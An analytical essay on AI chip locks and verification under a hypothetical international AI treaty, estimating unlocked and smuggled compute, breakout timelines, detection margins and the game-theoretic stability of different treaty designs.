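If a treaty came into force tomorrow, every existing AI chip would count as unlocked, and most of them are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a worldwide total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which would put about 14 million in the United States. A tenth of those could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the earlier example in about two weeks. In the first years of a treaty, China would therefore have more to fear from unlocked chips than the United States would.

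### How quickly locked chips would replace the old ones

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chips with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Manufacturers would first need one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, though this range is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. After the first new chips went on sale, the previous generation would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch's study of how Nvidia's chip generations have replaced one another. If manufacturers started work in December 2026, the changeover would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

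A simple model shows how the old chips lose their importance. Suppose that installed computing power doubles every ten months, every new chip has a lock, and no old chip wears out. After t months, total computing power is 2^(t/10) times what it was at the start, but the unlocked part is the same as before. Therefore:

**unlocked share = 2^(−t/10)**

After 30 months the share is 12.5%. After the 2.7 to 3.9 years in the displacement estimate, it is between 11% and 4%.

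Ten months now looks slightly too long. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. This figure describes sales, but if sales keep growing at that rate, the installed stock will eventually do so too. The stock itself tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which means it doubled about every 7.6 months. The next table shows how much the rate matters:

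| Installed computing power doubles every | Unlocked after 12 months | After 30 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months (the 2025 rate) | 33% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 9 months | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 months | 44% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 24 months (a sharp slowdown) | 71% | 42% | 18% |

Growth in the number of AI chips may well slow. *Technical Options* warns that if growth continued past 2030, AI chips would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. A treaty that limited training would probably also reduce demand for new chips, so the old, unlocked chips would remain a large share of the total for longer.

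A small share of unlocked chips can also be misleading. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside the system, not just their proportion. In the illustrative fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents, a 12.5% share is 125,000 unlocked chips, which would need about 154 days for the run that the whole fleet could finish in 19. If the fleet kept doubling for another 30 months, it would reach 8 million and the unlocked share would fall to 1.6%, but the same 125,000 chips could still finish the run in about 154 days.

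The displacement estimate has a similar weakness. Old chips stop mattering at the frontier because developers keep moving to larger training runs. If a treaty caps the size of those runs, a stock of chips large enough to break the cap in the first year is still large enough in the tenth. The 125,000 unlocked chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

### How a state could prepare

The model describes an average owner, and a state planning to break out would do better. Governments would spend years negotiating a rule that made locks compulsory, so every buyer would know it was coming. Huawei had much less notice of American plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to feed them data. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the plans leaked nearly six months before the rule took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the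 time to stockpile a year's supply. If a state used its warning to double its stock of unlocked chips from 125,000 to 250,000, it would cut the training time from 154 days to 77.

The other parties could try to add locks to old chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of existing chips, after which some would be returned to be fitted with new security hardware. Another approach, described in *Technical Options*, is to replace the part that connects a chip to the network with a version that can also check the chip's work. This would be quicker than redesigning the chip, but an attacker could more easily separate the added part from the chip. Recalling half of the 125,000 chips would double the training time to about 308 days, but a state that intended to break out would send in as few as it could. Firmware licences would be quicker still, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could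 choose not to install the update.

### Smuggled chips

China already has a large stock of chips that a census might miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its total computing power, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the speed assumed for the illustrative fleet, that many H100-equivalents could complete the target run in about 29 days, and 290,000 could complete it in about 67 days.

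Epoch reached its figure in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents left legal supply chains or went missing. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells, which gives a median of about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both depend on guesses. For example, Epoch assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

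Official records show only a tiny part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. Together they were worth $13.4 million, while a single case in Epoch's database involves $2.5 billion. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, partly because it examined only six months of government records.

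A government couldn't use all the smuggled chips at once, because they belong to many different buyers. The researcher Erich Grunewald says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shipments range from a handful of processors to 10,000. The government would have to find the chips, confiscate them, and install them in buildings with enough power and fast connections. That could take months, but it could do much of the work before the breakout.

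Locks would make future smuggling less useful, because a smuggled chip with a lock would still need licences. The main problem is chips smuggled before locks are introduced.

### Chips from the state's own factories

A state with its own chip industry can make some of the chips it lacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. That is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is likely to ship. In theory, one year of Huawei's output could complete the target run in about 22 days.

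The real figure would be considerably worse. Half of these chips are a version with slower memory, which Huawei designed for processing prompts in a finished model rather than for training. Huawei's software also gets less out of its hardware than Nvidia's does. Another 510,000 of the chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained from smugglers, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

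But a state doesn't need to match Nvidia to break out. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. On paper, those chips alone could complete the target run in about 238 days.

Legal imports could add far more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, the sale would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would have no lock either, so export decisions made now partly determine how well a later treaty could work.

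Domestic factories would matter less in a breakout if they had already been making locked chips under the treaty. The state would have to produce a version without the lock and wait about three months for the first wafers. At Huawei's 2026 rate, it would then gain about 73,000 H100-equivalents a month. Chips the state already had would provide most of its computing power in the first half-year.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

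Locks could also push buyers towards unlocked chips. The best test so far is the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to satisfy American export rules. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted its export in April 2025. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but at the end of that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including features for tracking it or switching it off remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such features. China then restricted imports of the H20.

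Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contains a remote off-switch, but the suspicion had some basis. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would also have officials study further features, which could include throttling a chip's performance.

The dispute shows that a government may reject a chip because it fears that a rival could control it, but it is much weaker evidence about the companies that use the chips. The Chinese government restricted the imports, and it had another reason to do so, since it wants its companies to buy from Huawei. Epoch's smuggling report notes that demand for black-market chips seemed to fall when Washington allowed H20 sales again, which suggests that many buyers were content with the legal product. It is unclear whether the black market recovered after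 China's own restriction. During the American ban, smugglers' customers had most wanted the B200, which Nvidia also makes, so a buyer who feared a secret Nvidia off-switch would hardly have been safer with a smuggled chip of that kind.

A treaty lock would differ from the feature that China feared, because both sides would know about it and neither could use it alone. But each government would have to believe that the lock did only what the treaty said. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that the parties could design the hardware together and justify every choice to one another. If the parties didn't trust each other enough for that, they could use duplicate parts from each bloc. By Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures, this might raise the cost of the security hardware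 from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. That extra cost seems small if the alternative is a rival that equips its data centres entirely with chips from its own factories and lets nobody inspect them.

### Chips that go missing

A state could also keep chips out of the system by claiming to have lost them, if real losses are common enough to make the claim believable. Suppose owners of a million chips normally lose 1% of them each year. A state could then hide 10,000 chips a year without looking unusual, and the first 10,000 could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 39 days.

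Licences largely solve the problem of missing chips for locked hardware, because the issuer can stop licensing any chip its owner reports lost. Aarne and Petrie would also withhold licences from any chip that turns out not to be where its owner registered it.

The state might try to get licences for its hidden chips by pretending that the requests come from registered ones. In Petrie's main design, the random number in each request doesn't identify the chip, so the issuer might not notice. But if the issuer grants only as many licences as there are chips on the register, each licence for a hidden chip leaves a declared chip without one. The state could move its computing power to a secret site but not increase it, and inspectors might wonder why so many declared chips were idle.

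On-chip enforcement doesn't work on missing chips that have no lock. To find those chips, the other parties need good records and inspectors who search in person.

### Registers, factory inspections and a limit of 16 chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that states could keep reliable accounts of how many AI chips there are, where they are and whether anyone has tampered with them, mainly by using methods that have already worked in nuclear arms control. The accounts would only need to be accurate enough to reveal very large numbers of secret or altered chips.

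Aarne and Petrie's register would also cover unlocked chips, data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips. Inspectors would look for unregistered clusters in data centres and check that no factory production line was making unregistered AI chips. They would confirm that each registered machine was still on its registered line, because a state could otherwise use it to equip a secret factory. Factories that make the security processors would have cameras and a resident observer from each major bloc, and the machines there might need authorisation from an international body before producing a different design.

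Aarne and Petrie expect the first census to achieve very high coverage fairly easily, since a few multinational companies own most of the chips and already keep records for export controls. Coverage may be that high worldwide, but not in every country. Epoch's figure of 660,000 smuggled chips is only about 3% of the global total, so a census that missed all of them would still cover 97% of the world's computing power, but it would miss a third of China's. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government could make its companies falsify their records, and that nobody could prove it had no secret data centre.

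The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California is stricter. It would ban any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

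The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²², and the 16-chip limit fits these thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need 18 days to reach the approval threshold and about five years to reach the ban. The chip limit is therefore a strong barrier to secret training, but a weaker one to open breakout. A state could legally keep 125,000 unlocked chips in about 7,800 separate groups of 16, then bring them together once it was ready to abandon the treaty. It would have to move the chips and build a network for them, and other governments would have a fair chance of noticing.

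Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them, so they would also restrict some AI research.

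Aarne and Petrie are less worried about consumer hardware and would probably exempt it. Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips, but intelligence agencies would probably notice a state collecting them in large numbers. Aarne and Petrie also argue that better algorithms help the owners of large fleets too, so those owners should stay ahead and could use their stronger models for defence. The disagreement is about what the treaty is for. Gaming cards hardly matter if it only has to govern the most advanced models at any given time, but every unlocked chip becomes more dangerous each year if the treaty has to permanently prevent anyone from having a particular capability, as Scher and colleagues want.

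### Hidden chips and verification

Hidden stockpiles weaken verification-only designs too. Reports from declared chips reveal nothing about a secret data centre, and chips made before reporting hardware existed cannot report.

Some verification methods, however, work on old chips without any changes to them. Inspectors can count H100s, seal the racks and monitor a data centre's network connections. These measures could begin years before locked chips made up most of the world's stock, but they would work only on chips whose location the inspectors knew.

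## How much time each design gives the other states

Locks slow a breakout down, while reports and inspections reveal it sooner. Both give the other parties time to respond. The time they have to spare is the margin:

**margin = breakout time − detection time − response time**

Breakout time is how long the state needs to get what it wants, which in this example is to finish the training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Detection time is how long the other parties take to find out. Response time is how long they need after that to choose a response and make it work. The margin is breakout time minus the sum of detection time and response time. If it is negative, the state finishes first.

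*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar test to a pause in AI development agreed by a leading country and a follower. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must detect this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. A fixed end date limits the danger, because the leader will restart on that date even if it hasn't detected the violation.

### An open seizure, step by step

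Without a lock, a state that openly seizes the illustrative fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents finishes the target run in about 19 days. The run needs 19.3 fleet-days, where one fleet-day is the work the whole fleet does in 24 hours.

Now suppose that 12.5% of the chips are unlocked and the rest have one-day licences:

1. On the first day every chip runs, which completes 1 fleet-day and leaves 18.3.
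2. From the second day only the 125,000 unlocked chips run. They complete one-eighth of a fleet-day each day.
3. At that speed the remaining work takes 18.3 × 8 = 146 days. The state finishes on day 147, after about five months.

If engineers remove the lock from every chip on day 60, the state has completed 1 + 59/8 = 8.4 fleet-days by then. The full fleet completes the remaining 10.9 fleet-days in 11 days, so the run ends around day 71.

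The next table assumes that the other parties notice the seizure within a day and need 30 days to respond. The 30 days are only an example, since the right figure depends on the response.

| Case | Run ends on day | Days left after detection | Margin with a 30-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 19 | 18 | −12 days |
| Lock holds | 147 | 146 | 116 days |
| Lock removed on day 60 | 71 | 70 | 40 days |
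| Lock removed as the licences expire | 19 | 18 | −12 days |

In the last case, the state has a firmware attack ready before the seizure, so the lock gives the other parties no extra time.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time gives these finishing days:

| Change | Lock holds | Lock removed on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 71 |
| 7-day licences | 105 | 66 |
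| 14-day licences | 56 | 56 |
| 30-day licences | 19 | 19 |
| 5% of chips unlocked | 367 | 75 |
| 25% of chips unlocked | 74 | 64 |

If the state removes the lock on day 30 instead of day 60, it finishes on day 45. If it removes the lock on day 7, it finishes on day 25.

The time it takes to remove the lock matters most. Each day that the lock survives delays the run by about 21 hours, and nobody knows whether a treaty-grade lock would last for a day or a year. The lock has to last just over two weeks for a 30-day response to succeed. The unlocked share matters a lot if the lock holds, but cutting it from 12.5% to 5% adds only four days if the lock fails on day 60. The parties can set the licence length directly, but they lose most of the benefit of the lock if licences last almost as long as the training run.

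The state could realistically remove every lock on the same day with a firmware attack, but not with most physical attacks. If it frees 800 chips a day from the moment the licences expire, as in the earlier example of physical unlocking, it finishes on about day 110, which leaves the other parties more than three months.

Locks also become more useful as fleets grow. Under a verification-only treaty, the breakout time halves whenever the fleet doubles, and a state with 2 million chips can finish the run in under ten days. If the number of unlocked chips stays at 125,000, an intact lock delays the finish until day 139. Even if the lock fails on day 60, the state doesn't finish until day 65.

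Gan finds a similar problem over the life of a pause, where a response plan that is fast enough at signing may be too slow a year later. At the start, a follower that secretly resumes work needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, because its stock of chips has kept growing. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the leader has lost its lead.

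Gan's figures come from an illustrative calibration. In it, the follower starts six months behind and compute doubles every six months, somewhat faster than the 7.6-month doubling time Epoch measured for the world's chip stock in 2025. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, its initial catch-up time falls from 12 months to 4.4 months.

### How quickly the other parties would notice

In an overt breakout, missing reports or the expulsion of inspectors would alert the other states within about a day, so detection takes up little of the time available to them.

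Hidden violations are harder to time, and several of the available figures describe something other than detection speed:

- **Attestation:** Nvidia's service checks chips daily, but only their firmware, so it might never notice forbidden training.
- **Inspections:** The IAEA's one-month goal for separated plutonium is the nearest precedent. It is a target for inspectors, not a measurement of how fast they catch cheats. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without waiting for new hardware.
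- **Satellites and power monitoring:** Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe the limit of satellites as a size. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones.
- **Intelligence:** Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of spying, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as unclear. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie.

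Satellites may help most before any chips are running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that data centres come online in stages over months or years, and that images show when workers clear the land and put on the roofs. Such images could therefore give other states a long warning of a large new secret site, but a state that puts its chips in an old factory avoids this construction stage.

Repeated inspections can make detection likely, even if each one is unreliable. Suppose inspectors visit a site every month and have a 30% chance of recognising the violation each time. The chance that they miss it six times in a row is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Inspectors can only do this at sites they know about and can enter.

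Gan's model shows why a treaty needs faster detection to give warning than to deter cheating. In the example, detection that takes 31 months on average is enough to make cheating unattractive, because the follower has a 32% chance of being detected before it catches up. But if the follower cheats anyway, it still has a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 10% would require detection that takes about five months on average.

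Baker and colleagues designed their system of six verification layers for violations that use thousands of chips for multiple months. The design suits a covert project, but a state that openly uses a million chips could finish the target run before some of the slower methods produced a result.

### A breakout that stays hidden

A covert violator has fewer chips, so its run takes longer. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, reports a colleague's median estimate that a well-run Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute.

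At the speed assumed for the illustrative fleet, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, half a percent of today's 20 million, would finish the target run in about 193 days. If the other parties need 30 days to respond, their margin is 133 days if they find the project after one month, 73 days if they find it after three months, and zero if they find it after 163 days. Locks don't change these figures, because the hidden chips in this example have none.

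The 0.5% estimate assumes good records. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that governments will be able to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, traced only 78% of chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. Epoch's search for large data centres found the buildings that house only 15% of chips. Governments should do better than Epoch because they can demand sales records and send inspectors. But if 300,000 H100-equivalents (1.5% of the world total) ended up in a single secret project, the run would take only 64 days.

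Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training needs less compute, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

But dividing the project among many sites has drawbacks. At 5,000 chips per site, the 100,000 chips would need 20 sites, each small enough for satellites to miss. If each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery during the run, the other parties would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. The run would probably also take longer than 193 days, because the sites would have to exchange data over slower connections.

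Once the state is discovered, it can stop hiding and seize its declared chips as well. The next table assumes that the 100,000 hidden chips are part of the fleet of 1 million, and that another 25,000 chips are unlocked.

| Project discovered on day | Share of run finished | Further days needed without a lock | Further days needed with one-day licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 16 | 123 |
| 90 | 47% | 10 | 75 |
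| 150 | 78% | 4 | 27 |

In this case, the lock helps even though the breakout began on chips that never had one. If the other parties discover the project on day 90, the lock gives them 75 days to respond instead of 10. If they discover it on day 150, even an intact lock leaves too little time for a 30-day response.

A state that could secretly use its declared fleet would be far more dangerous. By forging reports from all 1 million chips, it could finish the run in 19 days, less than the time between monthly inspections. Both designs depend on detecting such an attack early, because a state that had secretly broken the lock could use its chips the same way.

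*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats the agreement falling apart as a bigger worry than a secret project. It puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20%, while a co-author gives the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Both numbers are personal judgements, but they are a reason to plan for an open breakout as well as a hidden one.

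### What the other states could do with the time

**Ending their own restraint** is the quickest response, because the other parties can start the same training on their own chips without waiting for anyone. The argument against it is that it begins the race the treaty was supposed to prevent.

How quickly the other states can start depends on the design. With verification-only chips and a fleet the same size as the violator's, a state that notices after one day and decides after another week finishes eight days behind. With locks, that state also needs permission to start. If the other parties can sign their own licences without the violator, they lose little time. If the ruleset agreement requires every party to sign a change, the violator could refuse to release them. Aarne and Petrie warn that the others might then need longer to disable the restrictions on their own chips. A lock that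 lasted until day 60 would give them an extra 52 days, but this would help little if they needed six months to unlock their own fleet.

The other states also need data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the parties should have enough time to stay ahead of an outsider that has acquired the chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. It reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site takes 12 months. Ending their own restraint is therefore a realistic response to a 19-day breakout only for states that have kept their chips and data centres ready.

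Governments can announce sanctions within days and lift them if the violator backs down. But economic damage builds up slowly, and a state that expects to finish its breakout in 19 days may decide to endure it. Sanctions are more likely to work if a lock stretches the breakout to five months.

**Cutting chip supplies.** The supply chain is unusually easy to block. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But an embargo doesn't affect chips the state already has, so it mainly limits what happens after the first run. It would also be less effective against a state with its own chip factories.

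Sabotage, such as a cyberattack or damage to the power supply, could stop a run without open war. Cutting the power would work especially well in the first hours after a seizure if the chips had Petrie's off-switch, because they would lose their remaining allowance when the power failed. But the attackers would probably need to arrange access in advance, and the state could repair the damage or retaliate.

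Bombing the data centres could permanently destroy the chips, including any that never had a lock. But it would miss chips at undiscovered sites, and against a nuclear-armed state it could start a far worse conflict.

Plan A is meant to make the destruction of chips less dangerous. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it could not defend them from China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips before the other side could take them. Both countries would keep a smaller reserve, roughly in proportion to their strength before the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds the option of giving each side a kill switch for the other's new chips.

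This could shorten the response time considerably, because the parties would have settled in advance what to destroy and how. But each rival would have to put much of its computing power where the other could reach it, which is a lot to ask. A critique of the plan, *AI 2040*, objects that it has plenty of detail about watching and destroying compute but almost none about how the parties would make decisions. This gap is serious in a 19-day breakout, because a dispute over whether to act could use up most of the time.

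### Whether a few hours could be enough

Aarne and Petrie identify one situation in which enforcement would make a treaty more stable than verification would. A state might gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe while trying to, by breaking the rules only briefly. They argue that with almost immediate verification, the state would have to finish "in a matter of hours", which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025.

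The standard of a few hours is too strict because it leaves out response time. If the other parties notice the breakout within an hour but need 30 days to respond, the state has 30 days before they act. Under a verification-only treaty, a decisive gain within that month would be enough to defeat them.

The growth in computing power has also shortened the theoretical time for a training run. In theory, the 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States could do the target run in about 33 hours and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 40 minutes. China's roughly 2 million would need almost ten days for the target run. Nobody has trained a model on anything like a whole country's chips, and connecting them would take far longer than the calculation. The target run would also only match the size of one that a company had completed by 2025. A state that wanted a decisive lead over its rivals would probably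 need a much larger run, and then time to test and deploy the model.

AI systems might also speed up AI research so much that a short breakout produces a large lead. Gan models this with assumptions from the AI Futures Project. The model covers the distance from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but the second half of that distance takes only about three months, because better models make research faster. Even at its fastest, at the end, progress in Gan's equations covers only about 1% of the whole distance per day. Ten times as much compute would roughly triple that rate.

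On those assumptions, a decisive gain from research would take weeks or months, which supports Aarne and Petrie's judgement about hours. But the assumptions describe a scenario, and a smooth curve cannot rule out a sudden discovery. A temporary lead may also not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause passes the level at which the leader stopped, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts.

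In the same model, locks would slow research less than they would slow a single training run. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a state left with 12.5% of its chips would continue its research at about 35% of the previous speed. The research would take almost three times as long, while a training run would take eight times as long. A state with good automated researchers and a modest stock of unlocked chips could still make considerable progress while its main fleet is switched off.

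Aarne and Petrie's judgement is weakest for a state that only needs to run models it already has. The other states then don't gain any time from training, because the forbidden use can start as soon as the state controls the machines. If AI can only produce a military advantage through new equipment, such as a large fleet of drones, Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could agree not to build that equipment, a promise that would be relatively easy to verify. But they find it difficult to predict whether AI could also help through cyberattacks, persuasion or better military strategy, none of which would need new equipment.

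In the earlier example, the full fleet could run about 3 million copies of a large model. Without a lock, it could run them for a month, or 90 million copy-days. With one-day licences, it would run 3 million copies on the first day and 375,000 on each of the next 29, or about 14 million copy-days. The lock would therefore prevent about 85% of the month's use, but none of the use on the first day.

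That would be valuable against a long campaign of weapons research or repeated cyberattacks. It would do little against a single attack that the state had prepared before the seizure and could carry out in a few hours. Neither design gives the other parties useful time in that case, so they would have to rely on defences already in place, such as secure networks and backup power and communications.

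## Which design makes breaking out more tempting

The design of the chips affects whether a state will want to break out of the treaty. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple game between two states or blocs that have already signed a treaty. Each can keep to it or defect, which means secretly breaking the rules to get ahead. If one side detects the other's violation, it abandons the treaty too, and both race without restrictions.

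Three numbers decide whether defection pays:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, on a scale where keeping the treaty is worth 1. If U(W) is 2, a state values dominance twice as highly as the present balance of power.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over the AI systems.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins the race, if no catastrophe happens.

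Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. The expected value of defecting first is therefore the product of U(W), the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning. The treaty is stable if that product is less than the value of staying in it:

**U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1**

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, the treaty is stable if P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or 0.74. A state would need about a three-in-four chance of winning to gain from defecting. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to 1/1.8, or 0.56, slightly better than even odds.

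These inputs are rough. The value for P(doom) comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because the survey estimate allowed for possible cooperation between countries and probably left out lesser disasters. Their U(W) is a compromise between a value near 1, for a state that wants little beyond its present position, and a value between 2 and 10, for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their size.

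The threshold for P(W|D) changes a lot within that range:

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Between equal rivals, a defector has about a 50% chance of winning even if the other side responds instantly. Every threshold in the bottom row is lower than that, so a government that values winning at 3 would defect even if its rival noticed immediately. Better detection can't fix this, but a lock might if it stopped the defector's chips while its rival's kept running.

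One line in Aarne and Petrie's appendix is wrong. It says that cooperation is stable, whatever P(W|D) is, if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). To find the correct condition, suppose that the defector is certain to win, so P(W|D) is 1. The inequality then becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to:

**P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)**

The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and the published one is 67%, which is too cautious. The error is more serious above 2. If U(W) is 4, the correct threshold is 75%, but the published formula gives 25%. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, the treaty would then count as stable under the published formula, although any state with more than a 36% chance of winning would do better by defecting. The results of 0.74 and 0.56 don't depend on the faulty formula.

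### The prize for secretly defeating a lock

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement, in which chips report but don't enforce, would probably be more stable. The other side's chips can still run, so it can join the race as soon as it detects a violation. This keeps P(W|D) fairly close to 0.5.

In a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the rules, so a state that has secretly defeated its own locks faces rivals whose locks still work. If each side has a million chips and only an eighth of the rival's are unlocked, the defector starts with eight times as much usable computing power as its rival.

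The defector may also be able to stop its rival from catching up. If changes to the rules need its signature, it can refuse to sign a new ruleset that would free the other side's chips. If renewals need its signature too, it can let the existing rules expire, and its rival's chips will shut down. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make ruleset agreements unacceptable to many important states.

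The treaty has to hold even if a state finds a way around the lock, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. The danger shouldn't be averaged over all attempts to defeat the lock, because a state can keep to the treaty while its engineers work and defect only if they succeed. Suppose they have only a 10% chance of success, but success would give the state a 90% chance of winning the race. With the values from the main example, defection after they succeed would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.22, so the state would gain by leaving.

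The risk of exposure could still deter the state from looking. Suppose that if the rival discovers the research, the treaty ends and an even race begins, which is worth 1.35 × 0.5, or 0.675, to the state. The state then loses about 0.33 if the research is discovered and gains about 0.22 if it succeeds. At a 10% chance of success, the project is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 7%. A large workshop for physical attacks may be too easy to discover, but a small team studying firmware might stay below that threshold.

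Other states cannot be sure that nobody has found a way around the lock, so they have a reason to look for their own as insurance. If both sides found one, each could respond quickly, so P(W|D) would move back towards 0.5, but the lock would no longer restrain either side.

A state can also defeat a verification-only design in secret by forging its chips' reports, which gives it a head start until someone finds out. But the other side can then use its own chips immediately, whereas under a ruleset it must first find a way to free them from the rules.

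### How a sudden race could start

The unrestricted chips that let a state respond quickly are also the compute overhang that makes the collapse of a verification-only treaty dangerous.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* shows how this danger could grow under Plan A, the US–China deal proposed by the AI Futures Project. The deal would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let computing power increase. According to Forethought, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The essay uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast.

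A hundredfold increase is two factors of ten, so a collapse in 2033 would make the explosion 5², or 25, times as fast, and a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. A collapse in 2040 would make it 5⁴, or about 600, times as fast, and the same process would take less than a day.

The result depends heavily on the factor of five. Under Gan's square-root assumption, ten thousand times as much compute makes research only a hundred times as fast, so a year's progress would take almost four days. A 30-day response would be too late under either assumption.

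Better algorithms also make breaking out more tempting. Forethought points out that under Plan A, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A defector could start using the forbidden ones almost immediately. Chip locks could limit the computing power available to run them, but would not remove the knowledge of how they work.

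Oddly, the model implies that a more dangerous sudden race makes defection less attractive, because P(doom) is higher. Raising P(doom) from 10% to 30% lifts the threshold in the main example from 0.74 to 0.95. Aarne and Petrie note that this may make verification-only treaties more stable.

But a more stable treaty can still carry more risk. Suppose a verification-only treaty has a 10% chance of collapsing, and the race that follows has a 40% chance of catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 4%. A ruleset with a 20% chance of collapsing, but only a 10% chance of catastrophe in the race that follows, would carry a risk of 2%.

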